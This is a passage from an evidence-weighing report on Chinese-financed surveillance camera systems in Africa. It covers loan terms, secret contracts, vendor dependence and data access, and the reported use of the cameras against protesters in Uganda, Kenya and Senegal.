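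On those terms, the government would borrow $250 million and contribute $44 million of its own for a $294 million system. It would pay only interest for the first seven years, about $6 million a year. In the eighth year it would pay about $25 million, including principal, and the payments would then slowly fall. The interest would total about $88 million.

AidData estimates that 52% of the Nigerian loan was in effect a gift, because the repayments are due so late and the interest is so low. By that measure, the repayments on $250 million have a present value of about $119 million, and the government's own contribution brings the total to $163 million. A competitor who wanted cash for an equally good system would have to charge less than that to beat a Chinese price of $294 million. The loan can therefore make a Chinese system attractive even if the equipment is overpriced.

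But the government has to repay the loan whether or not the system works. By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid $181 million in interest and principal and still owed $307 million, with the last payment due in 2030. The network had already been idle for years because it was expensive to run and maintain, and vandals had badly damaged it.

### The lenders are state banks

The China Eximbank, the bank in the researchers' own example, belongs to the Chinese state and carries out government policy. ADF Magazine and Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) both cite the IDS study as saying that private Chinese banks provide the money, which is wrong in this example. Wakabi's phrase, "state-linked banks", is more accurate.

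The difference matters because a private bank would normally need to make a profit on the loan, while a state can accept a poor return to win contracts for its companies. Some loans are less generous. AidData's *China Construction Bank provides $70.3 million loan for Video Surveillance Project* describes a deal in Equatorial Guinea, which is not among the 11 countries. The lender was a state-owned commercial bank, and a state-owned insurer covered the loan.

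The table compares that loan with three from the China Eximbank, including one for Mauritius and one for Côte d'Ivoire. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project* describes the Mauritius loan, and the information on the Côte d'Ivoire loan also comes from AidData.

| Country | Year | Lender | Loan ($ million) | Interest rate | Length (years) | Years before repayment starts |
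|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2010 | China Eximbank | 399.5 | 2.5% | 20 | 7 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2016 | China Eximbank | 57.1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Mauritius | 2018 | China Eximbank | 73.7 | 2% | 20 | 7 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2019 | China Construction Bank | 70.3 | 4.9%, variable | 15 | 2.5 |

On Equatorial Guinea's terms, the $250 million loan in the example would cost over $100 million in interest, and the government would have to start repaying it within three years.

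### Secret contracts

A loan that a government must spend on Chinese equipment limits the bidding to Chinese companies, though they can still compete with each other. The Mauritian government avoided even that competition by using a national security exemption to bypass a public tender. Kasenally's *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* traces the project to an unsolicited offer from Huawei in 2015, when officials had been discussing an upgrade of the existing police cameras.

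The police then leased the system from Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, which borrowed from China Eximbank to pay part of Huawei's price. AidData puts the 20-year leases at $410 million for the cameras and command centre and $46 million for the radios. These add up to exactly the $456 million that the IDS researchers count as spending, so the figure is almost certainly rent, most of it not yet due.

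The Chinese loan was less than a sixth of the rent. Maintenance, interest and Mauritius Telecom's profit may account for much of the difference, but outsiders can't check this. When the National Audit Office asked for the leases, the police refused because of a non-disclosure clause, and the auditors saw only extracts. The auditors called the constitutionality of such clauses "questionable", since the constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records relating to the public accounts. They also found no payment vouchers or supporting documents for about $25 million of spending.

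Kasenally notes that confidentiality clauses are common in large projects with Chinese funding. But the Mauritian government itself chose to avoid a tender and to put a company between the police and Huawei, and the secrecy suited both sides.

### Dependence on the vendor

Wakabi warns that governments come to depend on foreign vendors for maintenance, system management and upgrades. The best evidence is a 2017 report by Kenya's auditor-general on a small system in Nairobi. Kenya had hired the Chinese company Nanjing Les for the system in 2012 and paid about $3.8 million. Jili summarises the report in *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), a paper from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

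The auditors found that senior staff who went to China to learn how to operate the system spent the visit inspecting parts instead. The police could not run the control room, the manual was in Chinese, and the contractor maintained the system. Most of the cameras in the central business district stopped working within months.

This was one badly planned project, and better training might have prevented much of the trouble. It also did not lock Kenya in to Nanjing Les, since the government later brought in Huawei to install a much larger system. Mauritius also replaced older cameras when it bought Huawei's package. Governments can change vendors to get out of a maintenance contract, but these two changed vendors by buying a new system, which is expensive.

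Jili has since argued more broadly that governments buy surveillance technology to strengthen the state but weaken its sovereignty by outsourcing police functions to companies such as Huawei. The Kenyan audit supports part of this argument, because a police force that cannot operate its own control room has lost some control over its work. That does not show that the contractor decides whom the police watch.

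### Who can reach the data?

Data sovereignty is a state's ability to decide who holds and uses data about its people. The IDS researchers want governments to protect it in their contracts and to limit data transfers abroad, according to Biometric Update.

There is some evidence of foreign access. CSIS describes a deal under which Zimbabwe sends biometric data to the Chinese company CloudWalk, which uses it to develop facial recognition. The government would have consented to this transfer, though the people whose faces are in the data presumably did not. CSIS does not report how much data Zimbabwe has sent.

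In Kenya, the auditors found that weak access controls on the Nairobi system made it easier for an outsider to get in or plant malicious code, but they did not report that anyone had done so. Maintenance staff can often see what is on the machines they repair, so a vendor that maintains a system may have access to its data even if the contract does not mention data.

In Mauritius, it isn't clear which local body holds the recordings. The government says the police hold them, but police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held them. The company replied that the data was at the Government Online Centre, a public data centre.

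The greater fear is that the Chinese government could secretly obtain the footage. Researchers have found serious security flaws in Hikvision products, and some suspect that the company put them there on purpose. Chinese laws, including the 2017 intelligence law, also require companies to comply with state demands for data and give them little chance to refuse.

But Jili found no evidence from Kenya, South Africa or Uganda that Hikvision and the Chinese authorities had worked together to steal data, and wrote that nobody could prove similar allegations against Huawei. This is only modestly reassuring, because a secret transfer would be hard to detect and few outsiders can inspect the systems. The concern also extends beyond China. Gagliardone points out that Edward Snowden's leaks showed the US National Security Agency exploiting American companies, including Cisco and Google.

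A separate allegation is that Huawei employees helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents. If true, it would show that a vendor helped its customers, but not that data had gone to Beijing.

### Guinea and the count of 26 countries

On 13 March 2026, the day after IDS published its report, Guinea's transitional authorities signed a $56 million agreement, according to ADF Magazine. China Eximbank is lending the money for the 324 sites, which average about $173,000 each. The news site Imedias had reported an earlier €50 million framework agreement, probably for the same project, with Chinese finance and Huawei as the builder. The earlier agreement included facial recognition, software that analyses behaviour, a command centre and traffic control. Guinea's planning minister, Ismaël Nabé, justified it as a way to protect citizens and investments.

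At least 26 African countries, nearly half the total, have Chinese systems running, planned or stalled, according to an article on the Guinea deal in the *China-Africa Security Radar*, which Shinn summarises.

Earlier counts were lower. In 2019, Gagliardone counted 16 countries with Huawei contracts and five with ZTE projects, although the Huawei list has only 15 names. Those 15 include nine of the 11 countries in the IDS report, all except Senegal and Mozambique. In 2023, Jili counted about 22 countries that had digital surveillance contracts with companies like Huawei.

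Part of the apparent growth may come from the different definitions. The evidence is clearer for individual countries. Cameroon, for example, started with 70 Huawei cameras in 2014, and its government reportedly hopes to have 24,000, according to the China Global South Project.

### Chinese policy or African demand?

One explanation for the spread is Chinese policy. In 2015, as part of the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, Chinese officials began promoting the Digital Silk Road to help Chinese technology companies expand abroad. CSIS reports that Chinese state banks require borrowers to use Chinese suppliers, and that subsidies let Huawei and ZTE charge 30–40% less than Western competitors.

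Sellers also seek out customers. Huawei initiated contact in Mauritius, and it sent Equatorial Guinea a financing proposal a few months before the government signed its loan. In Kenya, Huawei and the ICT ministry jointly conceived a $172.7 million project at Konza, a planned technology city, according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics. Chinese concessional loans fund the project, which includes a data centre and a safe city system.

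Jili and Gagliardone put more weight on what African governments want. Jili argues that leaders want these systems to deal with crime and terrorism and to fill gaps in digital infrastructure. In Kenya, for example, al-Shabaab militants had killed 67 people in a 2013 attack on a Nairobi shopping centre. Gagliardone thinks China lent for telecommunications mostly because African governments asked it to, and that it used the loans to build good relations rather than to export a Chinese model of the internet.

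Gagliardone's evidence is the pattern of Chinese lending. Loans for African communications rose from nothing in 2000 to peaks of over $2 billion in 2006 and 2013, with large falls in between. Only 27 countries received any, and Ethiopia got almost half of the $6.8 billion lent between 2000 and 2016. A Chinese campaign to spread one system across the continent would probably have produced steadier and more even lending. However, the loans were for communications in general, and the data ends before many of the safe city deals, so this is weak evidence about cameras.

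The timing is better evidence that the Digital Silk Road did not start the trade, though the programme may have accelerated it. Nigeria signed its contract with ZTE in 2010, Kenya hired Nanjing Les in 2012, and Mauritius had a Chinese government loan for street cameras and police radios as early as 2005, according to AidData.

Jili also notes that a country's type of government poorly predicts whether it buys Chinese surveillance technology. This suggests that China will sell to almost anyone rather than selecting dictatorships as customers.

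The two explanations are compatible. Demand helps to explain why governments want cameras at all, and Malawi's refusal of a Chinese package shows that an offer alone does not guarantee a sale. Cheap credit helps to explain why governments buy from China, and probably why they buy so much. Mauritius might have settled for better police cameras if nobody had offered it a nationwide system with a loan attached. The phrase "African demand" is slightly misleading, because the buyers were governments that rarely consulted the public.

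### How Huawei and the Chinese government respond

Adam Lane of Huawei Kenya said in 2019 that the company's role was to "develop, install, deploy, and maintain the technology" at the request of the police, who were responsible for using it lawfully. Jili objects that this account places all the blame on the police and ignores the consequences of selling the systems. By including maintenance in the company's role, Lane also acknowledged that Huawei stays involved after installation.

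Marina Rudyak of Heidelberg University told *Jeune Afrique* that the Chinese government presents the technology as a means to stability, security and development. ADF Magazine repeats her remarks. The US military publishes the magazine, so its choice of material on China deserves some caution, though Rudyak is an independent academic. A 2011 Chinese white paper on foreign aid similarly promised help without political conditions.

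Gagliardone noticed that Chinese officials avoided describing China as a model for others, while Huawei and ZTE advertised the success of their systems in Chinese cities and claimed the systems would reduce crime.

### Suppliers from other countries

South Korean, Israeli and American companies have a much smaller share of this market, and non-Chinese equipment is often used alongside Chinese equipment. In Johannesburg, Huawei cameras work with products from Hikvision and the South African company Vumacam. Gagliardone reports that private security networks in wealthy South African neighbourhoods have added facial recognition and crime prediction software from Australia and Israel.

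Western governments and companies have played a larger part in the surveillance of communications. Ethiopia borrowed over $3 billion from China for its telecommunications network, but the US National Security Agency was the first to train Ethiopia's intelligence services to tap online communications, under a programme that began in 2002. Ethiopia also bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team and from a firm based first in Britain and later in Germany. It used Hacking Team's services to obtain the communications of journalists and opposition leaders abroad.

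Ethiopia's government assembled its surveillance system from whichever countries would help, which supports the argument that African demand drives these purchases. It also suggests that restricting only Chinese sales would leave a determined government with other options. Those options would probably cost more, and no Western lender is known to have matched China Eximbank's terms for street cameras.

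## How have Uganda and Kenya used their systems?

Ugandan police have said publicly that they used street cameras to find people after protests in November 2020. This is the best-documented political use of the cameras in either country. There is no comparable admission from Kenya, where the clearest examples are the response to a terrorist attack and a case of alleged corruption. Unknown men abducted Kenyan protesters in 2024 and 2025, but it is not clear that cameras helped find them.

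The table grades the evidence for each use. A police statement that cameras led to arrests is fairly strong evidence that they did, although the police have a reason to exaggerate what an expensive system can do. None of the evidence comes from court records.

| Country and date | Reported use | Technology | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2018 | Reading an opposition leader's messages | Spyware | Newspaper investigation |
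| Uganda, 2020 | Finding people after protests | Cameras, face and plate recognition | Official statement |
| Uganda, 2021 | Identifying gunmen who shot a minister | Cameras | Testimony of the minister |
| Uganda, 2026 | Watching journalists and the opposition around an election | Unknown | Testimony for the watching, inference for cameras |
| Kenya, 2016 | Finding people who had defaulted on loans | Command centre | Newspaper report |
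| Kenya, 2019 | Responding to an attack on a hotel | Cameras and satellite positioning | Police and company testimony |
| Kenya, 2024–25 | Finding protesters, some of whom unknown men abducted | Unknown | Inference for cameras |

### Uganda's purchase

In 2018, after unidentified people on motorcycles had killed a series of prominent Ugandan politicians and officials, President Yoweri Museveni announced a nine-point security plan. It included electronic number plates, which he said would let the police trace the owner of a vehicle found at a crime scene. The government bought a $126 million Huawei camera system in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023).

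In October 2018, the police already had a control room at Natete police station in Kampala that served 18 other stations, and some of their cameras could read number plates at night (Uganda Mirror, 2018). In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*, the police said the installation around the capital was about 85% complete by August 2019. That November, Museveni opened the first phase of a national command centre at police headquarters (Uganda Mirror, 2019).

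Much of the money appears to have come from a British bank. Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* reported that Uganda's parliament approved a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered in 2019 to expand the camera network. Uganda is therefore an exception to the usual pattern of Chinese equipment bought with a Chinese state loan. *Surveillance State*, by the Ugandan rights group Unwanted Witness, found that parliament did not know the details of the Huawei contract or how the government had awarded it.

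The IDS researchers put Uganda's spending at $189 million, $63 million more than the Huawei purchase. In March 2025 the police told Parliament they needed $62 million for a third phase, which was still being designed, according to Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025). If the researchers added this request to the Huawei purchase, a third of their figure for Uganda is money the police had asked for but not received.

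### How many cameras, and how many work?

The police installed 3,233 cameras in and around Kampala, then 2,446 in 10 other cities, in smaller towns and along highways. The total, 5,679, is close to the 5,709 in Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* and somewhat above the IDS count of about 5,000. But a source inside the project told Daily Monitor that it includes ordinary cameras as well as ones for facial recognition and number plates. If so, the IDS count of "smart" cameras in Uganda includes many that only record.

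Members of Parliament have complained that cameras often miss crimes or produce very poor pictures. One said that a police officer was killed near a camera and the police could not produce an image of the killers. The parliamentary defence committee found that repairing gaps in the first two phases would cost 187 billion shillings (about $50 million), nearly half of what the government had borrowed. According to the newspaper's source, contractors never built some of the fibre links, the Kampala cameras lacked the memory cards meant to store footage during power cuts, and one police region had only one technician for over 600 kilometres of cable.

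David Muhoozi, the junior minister for internal affairs, replied that on average 85% to 95% of the cameras were working, and 100% in some districts, according to UG Bulletin. Both accounts could be true, because a camera may be switched on and still produce nothing useful if its lens is dirty or its link to the server is down.

Uganda has also changed who maintains the system. After the US imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019, the internal affairs ministry gave the work to a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates. The change shows that a government can replace a foreign maintenance contractor without buying a new system. In May 2026 President Museveni sent three senior officials on leave, including the head of police ICT, over allegations that officials had blocked the company's payment while demanding kickbacks. Sanyu FM reports that he told the State House Anti-Corruption Unit to keep investigating.

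### The claim that Huawei staff helped to intercept messages

In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan intelligence officers spy on Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition politician whose real name is Robert Kyagulanyi. The Guyanese newspaper Kaieteur News (2019) reprinted the article. It describes the following events in 2018:

1. A police surveillance unit received orders to intercept Wine's encrypted communications.
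2. Six officers spent days trying to get into Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, but failed.
3. They asked for help from Huawei staff who worked in their offices. The technicians got into a WhatsApp group within two days, according to one senior officer.
4. The authorities used what they learned to stop planned street rallies, and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters.

The reporters interviewed over a dozen senior security officials in several African countries and saw internal police documents that named the engineers. But no Ugandan officer made the claim on the record, and the newspaper did not publish the documents. It found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about the work, that anyone spied for the Chinese government, or that a special feature of Huawei's network made the interception possible.

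Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had neither the contracts nor the capabilities for such work. Don Wanyama, Museveni's spokesman, told the news agency AFP it was "totally false" that Huawei had helped Uganda spy on opponents (SecurityWeek, *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*). The Chinese embassy in Kampala also rejected the story. Another government spokesman, Ofwono Opondo, gave a less complete denial. He confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies but declined to discuss interception.

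The same investigation alleged that Huawei employees in Zambia had helped to locate opposition bloggers. Zambia's ruling party had announced on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down, and its spokesman told the reporters that Huawei worked with the telecommunications regulator against "fake news". Huawei denied any dealings with the unit involved, and a Zambian government spokeswoman called the article malicious. The party's statements make Huawei's general denial harder to accept, but they are not evidence about Uganda. The police documents and the number of officials interviewed make the Ugandan allegation plausible, but it is unproven.

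The officers used spyware to try to read messages on phones, and street cameras played no part. The police spokesman Fred Enanga denied that the force used Huawei's technology to monitor the opposition, but confirmed that the new camera system was in use, according to BusinessDay. The episode adds little to the evidence about safe city systems, except that the company supplying the cameras had staff working alongside the intelligence officers who watched the opposition.

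### The arrests after the November 2020 protests

Before Uganda's 2021 election, opposition politicians expected the police to use the cameras against them. Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change called the CCTV project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

On 18 and 19 November 2020, Ugandans protested against the arrest of two presidential candidates. On the second day, the government announced that it would use the cameras to find and arrest "rioters", as Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reported. Museveni accused them of trying to create violence to prevent the election.

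The police then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to a report by the news site Quartz, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* suggests that the police had traced all 836 with the cameras, but the original wording could mean anything from a handful to several hundred.

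Human Rights Watch says the police also confirmed using facial recognition and number plate recognition to find alleged protesters before the election. The police did not explain how. Officers might have watched recordings and recognised people they knew, or taken a face from the footage and searched for it among stored photos. Uganda collects photos and fingerprints for its national identity cards, but it is unclear whether the police searched those records.

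The government bought the cameras for ordinary policing, such as finding someone who set fire to a shop. Using the footage to find someone who only marched is repurposing. The police figure does not separate these two uses. Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters during this period, so some of the arrests were abusive, but it is not known whether cameras led the police to those people.

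Wakabi went further in the CIVICUS interview, saying that Uganda uses facial recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters even after protests have ended. The 2020 police statement partly supports this, since the police identified people after the event. Wakabi named no case of continued monitoring, so that part of the claim rests on expert testimony.

### A shooting that the cameras helped to solve

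The government's best example dates from June 2021. In a Kampala suburb, four gunmen on motorcycles fired 56 bullets into the car of Katumba Wamala, then the works and transport minister. Katumba survived, but the attack killed his daughter. It closely resembled the murders that had prompted Museveni's security plan.

Katumba told MPs in October 2026 that camera footage had helped identify the attackers, who are now on trial. Kimathi (2026) reports in *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* that the gunmen had concealed their number plates. Plate readers would therefore have been little use, and investigators must have followed the motorcycles or riders some other way.

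Katumba belongs to the government that bought the system, but also has a personal interest in the police catching the right people. This is a better example than a general claim that the cameras work, because a court can test the footage at the trial. Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, told the same hearing that the Huawei cameras worked, apart from some with technical faults.

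Police may now be using the cameras more in everyday work. They arrested over 2,300 people in and around Kampala during two weeks in June 2026, after public alarm about kidnapping, robbery and murder. allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026) notes that law enforcement agencies increasingly rely on such technology, but does not say how many of the arrests resulted from its use.

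### Trackers in every vehicle

In July 2021 Uganda announced an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System, which can track vehicles without cameras. The system requires vehicle owners to buy new number plates and install a tracking device with a SIM card. The device reports the vehicle's position over the mobile network, and the police can see this position in real time at their national command centre. The government launched the project in November 2023, with fees of about $13 to $190 per vehicle.

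Tracking vehicles is more intrusive than number plate recognition because a tracker can also record a vehicle's route between cameras and where it parks. Human Rights Watch called it "unchecked mass surveillance of all vehicles at all times". The transport ministry told the organisation that the project would also add cameras for number plates, faces and traffic density to complement the existing police network.

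The deal is worth $257 million, according to Kimathi. That is more than the $189 million IDS reports for all of Uganda's spending, so the researchers must have left out most or all of the deal. Uganda's surveillance of movement is therefore considerably more expensive than IDS reported, and a smaller share of it is Chinese.

A parliamentary committee was investigating the deal in October 2026. Its chair, Mwine Mpaka, confirmed that the police cannot track the plate itself. The tracking comes from the separate device inside the vehicle, which many owners may not have known about. Mpaka also questioned how Global Security gained access to the police command centre. *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there’s no law* (2026), an article by Uri Ludger of the research group Thraets, adds that no published rules govern who can search the data and why, or how long the operator keeps it.

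The transport ministry plans to link the vehicle register to owners' phone numbers and email addresses. The ministry says it wants to contact owners when somebody tampers with a plate, but the link would also make it easier to identify a person from a vehicle's location.

Otafiire told MPs that while he ran the internal affairs ministry, the system was "useless". He had warned that it might not be compatible with the police cameras, and that the government had left security agencies out of the negotiations, according to allAfrica's *Otafiire Tells Parliament How He Opposed Digital Number Plates Project* (2026). Katumba, whose ministry had handled transport, did not know whether the two systems were connected.

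No one appears to have documented officers using a tracker to follow a critic. The hearings show that the government has bought devices that could do this, but not how often they work or whom the police have looked up.

### The January 2026 election

Museveni won a seventh term on 15 January 2026 after a violent campaign. The government cut internet access two days before the vote. Museveni's son, the army chief Muhoozi Kainerugaba, said afterwards that security forces had detained 2,000 opposition supporters and killed 30 (Reuters, in Creamer Media's *Uganda detains 2 000 opposition supporters, kills 30 after disputed election*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026) concluded that the army and police had probably killed at least 16 people by unlawful force between 15 and 18 January.

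There is good testimony that the security forces were watching people. Six journalists described their work in the Reuters Institute's *How Ugandan reporters managed to cover the latest election* (2026). One, the television reporter Kamana Ivan Walunyolo, said that a friend with ties to intelligence had phoned to ask for his location and then told him to stay there, because security forces expected him to head for a violent incident nearby. They could have predicted this from his phone, from an informer, or by assuming that a reporter would go to the scene. None of the six attributed the surveillance to street cameras.

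Wine's own cameras were probably the only ones that feature prominently in accounts of the crackdown. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that Wine posted online that soldiers had raided his home and switched off the electricity and the CCTV. Soldiers did not need facial recognition to find the home of the country's best-known opposition leader, since it is more useful for identifying unknown people in a crowd. Police used it that way in 2020 and may have done so again in 2026, but the 2026 use is an inference from their earlier conduct.

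The arrests continued after the election. In July 2026, Human Rights Watch reported in *Uganda: Military Seizing Government Critics* that soldiers were seizing critics and holding them incommunicado before handing them over for prosecution. In November, Kisakye wrote in *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* (2026) that Uganda would have to defend its growing restrictions on digital rights at a UN Human Rights Council review.

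### Kenya's purchase

Kenya's government wanted street cameras before al-Shabaab attacked the Westgate shopping centre in September 2013, though it later used the attack to justify them. It had hired Nanjing Les for a small system in Nairobi in 2012, and the Jubilee coalition had promised cameras in its manifesto before winning the March 2013 election. In May 2014 the government contracted Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, to build a national police communication and surveillance system, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The attack probably explains the size and speed of that purchase better than it explains the original idea.

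Jubilee had also promised to "buy Kenyan", which may help explain why Safaricom held the contract although Huawei supplied the technology. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (Jili, 2022) describes 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance devices across Nairobi, with a command centre that supported 195 police stations and over 9,000 officers. President Uhuru Kenyatta later said that Nairobi and Mombasa had almost 2,000 working cameras.

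These numbers are almost the same as the 2,000 smart cameras that the IDS researchers counted as of 2025, even though Kenya planned in 2019 to extend the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret. Either the expansion added very few cameras or the researchers used an old figure.

Kenya's police run the system from their headquarters, and Huawei and Safaricom have maintained it. The cameras are capable of facial recognition and draw on biometric data from several sources, according to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*, published by the American privacy organisation EPIC. The government has also bought facial recognition from Hikvision for central Nairobi, from the Hong Kong-based company SenseTime for border posts, and from Japan's NEC for Mombasa airport, with support from a Japanese-funded project. It is unclear whether these systems share a watchlist, or how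 often the police run face searches on the Nairobi cameras.

### A hotel attack and a debt collector

Al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel in January 2019. *Huawei’s surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) reports that the command centre used satellite positioning to find the nearest responders, sent them to the scene, and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle. The siege ended in less than 24 hours.

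Kenya had bought the system for this kind of emergency, and it plausibly helped. The two people who say it did are Adam Lane, a Huawei executive, and David Mwangi, a police officer. Mwangi said the system had made "a difference between life and death", but he was still at police college at the time and watched the attack on television. Neither account makes clear how much of any benefit came from the cameras and how much from better radios and dispatching, which a government could buy without recording everyone in the street.

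The best-documented alleged abuse in Kenya involved debt collection rather than politics. In May 2016 *The Nairobian* reported that a private auctioneer had worked with a senior traffic officer at the command centre to find people who had defaulted on loans, and then seized their property. Francois repeats the allegation without saying whether anyone investigated or prosecuted the officer. If true, it shows that one employee could use a police system for private business. This matters for the political cases too, because an officer could look up a protester for someone else in the same way.

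### The protests and abductions of 2024 and 2025

Young Kenyans began protesting in June 2024 against a bill that would have raised taxes, and some broke into Parliament on 25 June. President William Ruto withdrew the bill. In the following months, men who did not identify themselves took dozens of government critics from homes and streets. Some of the critics came back after days or weeks, but others did not. Protests and police violence resumed in 2025.

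According to a summary by CMS, the IDS researchers say that activists were monitored around these protests and that several were abducted. CMS does not specify how anyone found them. The police denied carrying out abductions. In December 2024, Ruto said the abductions would stop, which implied that the state had some power to stop them, but he did not say who was responsible.

Whoever took these people had to choose them and then find them. Social media could have been enough to choose them, since facial recognition adds little when a target has already published a name and a photo. Protesters organised openly online, often under their own names, and several of those who disappeared in December 2024 had posted images mocking Ruto.

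In most of Kenya, the authorities are more likely to find someone through phone records than through cameras, because the known police cameras are concentrated in Nairobi and Mombasa and the protests reached many other towns. Kenyan journalists alleged in 2024 that security agencies had traced suspects through Safaricom's call and location data. Safaricom replied that it shares customer data only under a court order.

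Police in Nairobi and Mombasa could still have used cameras to search footage of a march for an unknown organiser, or to follow a car by its number plate to the place where its owner was staying. Safaricom's part in building the camera network is a reason to suspect that the police combine camera and phone data, but it does not prove that they do. So far, there is solid evidence that government critics were abducted. It is alleged that the police used phone data to trace suspects, and it is only an inference that street cameras played a part.

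## How have Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique used their systems?

A university lecturer in Dakar says Senegalese security forces used street cameras to arrest opposition protesters between 2021 and 2024, but no police or court records are given to support the claim. Police officers in Mozambique said in 2019 that the cameras there did not work, and it is unclear whether that has changed. There is very little public evidence on how Rwanda uses its cameras.

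### Senegal's purchase

In February 2018 Senegal and China Eximbank signed a loan of 1.05 billion yuan and a grant of 200 million yuan for the first phase of the Smart Senegal programme. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan for Phase 1* lists five parts. Safe City includes the cameras, and the other four are technology for schools and universities, service centres for citizens, a submarine internet cable, and public Wi-Fi. Huawei was the contractor and started work in January 2019.

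The loan was worth $167 million at the exchange rate at the time, about 6.3 yuan to the dollar. The IDS researchers give the same figure for Senegal's surveillance spending, so they probably counted the whole loan, including the cable, the Wi-Fi and the classrooms. This would explain why Senegal's spending per camera is so high, at $334,000.

The cost of the cameras alone is not public. As an illustration, if Safe City received an equal fifth of the loan, it would have cost about $33 million, or $67,000 per camera, close to the average for countries with both spending and camera figures. That would reduce the $2 billion total by more than $130 million.

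Several other sums appear in accounts of Senegal's borrowing from China, and some are probably the same money under another name.

| Amount | Date | Recorded purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 billion yuan loan (about $167 million) | February 2018 | Smart Senegal, first phase |
| 200 million yuan grant (about $32 million) | February 2018 | Smart Senegal, first phase |
| $150 million loan | August 2018 | Smart Senegal |
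| $148 million loan | 2021 | "Restructuring" of the Diamniadio data centre |
| $85 million loan | Project launched in 2016 | Government broadband and a data centre at Diamniadio |
| $83.3 million loan | Not given | Data centre at Diamniadio |

The $85 million and the $83.3 million are almost certainly the same loan. *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* (Niang, 2025) lists the $85 million under a national broadband project that included a data centre at Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. AidData gives $83.3 million as the loan for the same data centre. Neither source connects this money to street cameras, so $85 million is not the price of Senegal's safe city system. The confusion may have arisen because AidData describes the data centre as part of Smart Senegal.

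The $150 million figure probably refers to the same 2018 loan. Senegal drew that money in 2019 and 2020, when 1.05 billion yuan was worth about $150 million. However, AidData has not determined whether there were two loans. The $148 million figure comes from a Boston University database, and AidData has not confirmed it.

### Senegal's cameras and who runs them

Niang counts nearly 500 cameras in 13 Senegalese cities, an average of fewer than 40 per city, while Kampala alone has more than 3,000. Senegal's system also includes at least 625 communication devices for the security forces. Niang counts five command centres but names only four places: Dakar, Saly, Saint-Louis and Kaolack. *Dakar's Smart City Initiatives*, a case study from January 2026, counts four centres, so either one city has two or one of the counts is wrong.

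The defence and security forces run the centres. According to the case study, no independent body appears to oversee them, internal police procedures govern the storage of footage, and the public does not know how long the police keep it.

It is also uncertain how much the software can do. Niang writes that the cameras work with facial recognition. The case study bases the same conclusion only on the word "intelligent" in descriptions of the cameras and on what Huawei has sold elsewhere, so it does not really confirm Niang's account.

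### The arrests of 2021 to 2024

In March 2021 the arrest of Ousmane Sonko, leader of the opposition party Pastef, set off riots in several Senegalese cities. A woman had accused him of rape, which he denied. Unrest returned several times over the next three years as the case went through the courts.

Niang reports that the authorities arrested 2,000 Pastef members in this period and used the Safe City system to arrest "many rioters", including some at the University of Dakar. The article cites no police statement, trial or witness for this claim, though Niang teaches at the university and may well have spoken to people who were there. The 2,000 is the total number of arrests, and the cameras may have contributed to only a few of them.

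One technical detail in the article is wrong. Niang writes that the cameras could "unmask" people through a technology called "ELTE". Huawei's eLTE is a private 4G radio network, which can carry police video and voice calls but does not analyse faces. Facial recognition can sometimes match a masked person from the area around the eyes, but it can't show what is under the mask. The police may still have made the arrests Niang describes, but the mistake suggests that the explanation of how they did it came from rumour or sales material rather than from someone who had used the system.

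The cameras may also have come too late to help the police in March 2021. Huawei was due to finish the first phase that January, but the data centre didn't open until June. If the cameras were equally late, they would have been available only for the later riots. With so few cameras in each city, much of the rioting must have taken place out of their view. The police could also have used the many phone videos that people posted online.

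The police could plausibly have used the cameras this way, since they had them and were looking for rioters. But as with the Ugandan arrests, it is unclear how many of the people they found had committed crimes and how many had only supported the opposition.

Unusually, Senegal's opposition then won power. Pastef, whose members the police had arrested, has governed since 2024 and now controls the system that may have helped to find them. It could settle much of the question of whether the system did so by publishing the command centres' search logs, if they exist. The case study describes the cameras as still operating in January 2026. Two months earlier, Senegalese officials had visited Togo to study a biometric identity system. Senegal could one day connect such a system to its cameras.

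### Mozambique's purchase

Mozambique's street cameras were part of a larger project to intercept phone and internet communications. Global Voices reported in 2016 that the Casa Militar, the president's military office, bought the interception system between 2012 and 2014 for about $140 million, and that ZTE installed it.

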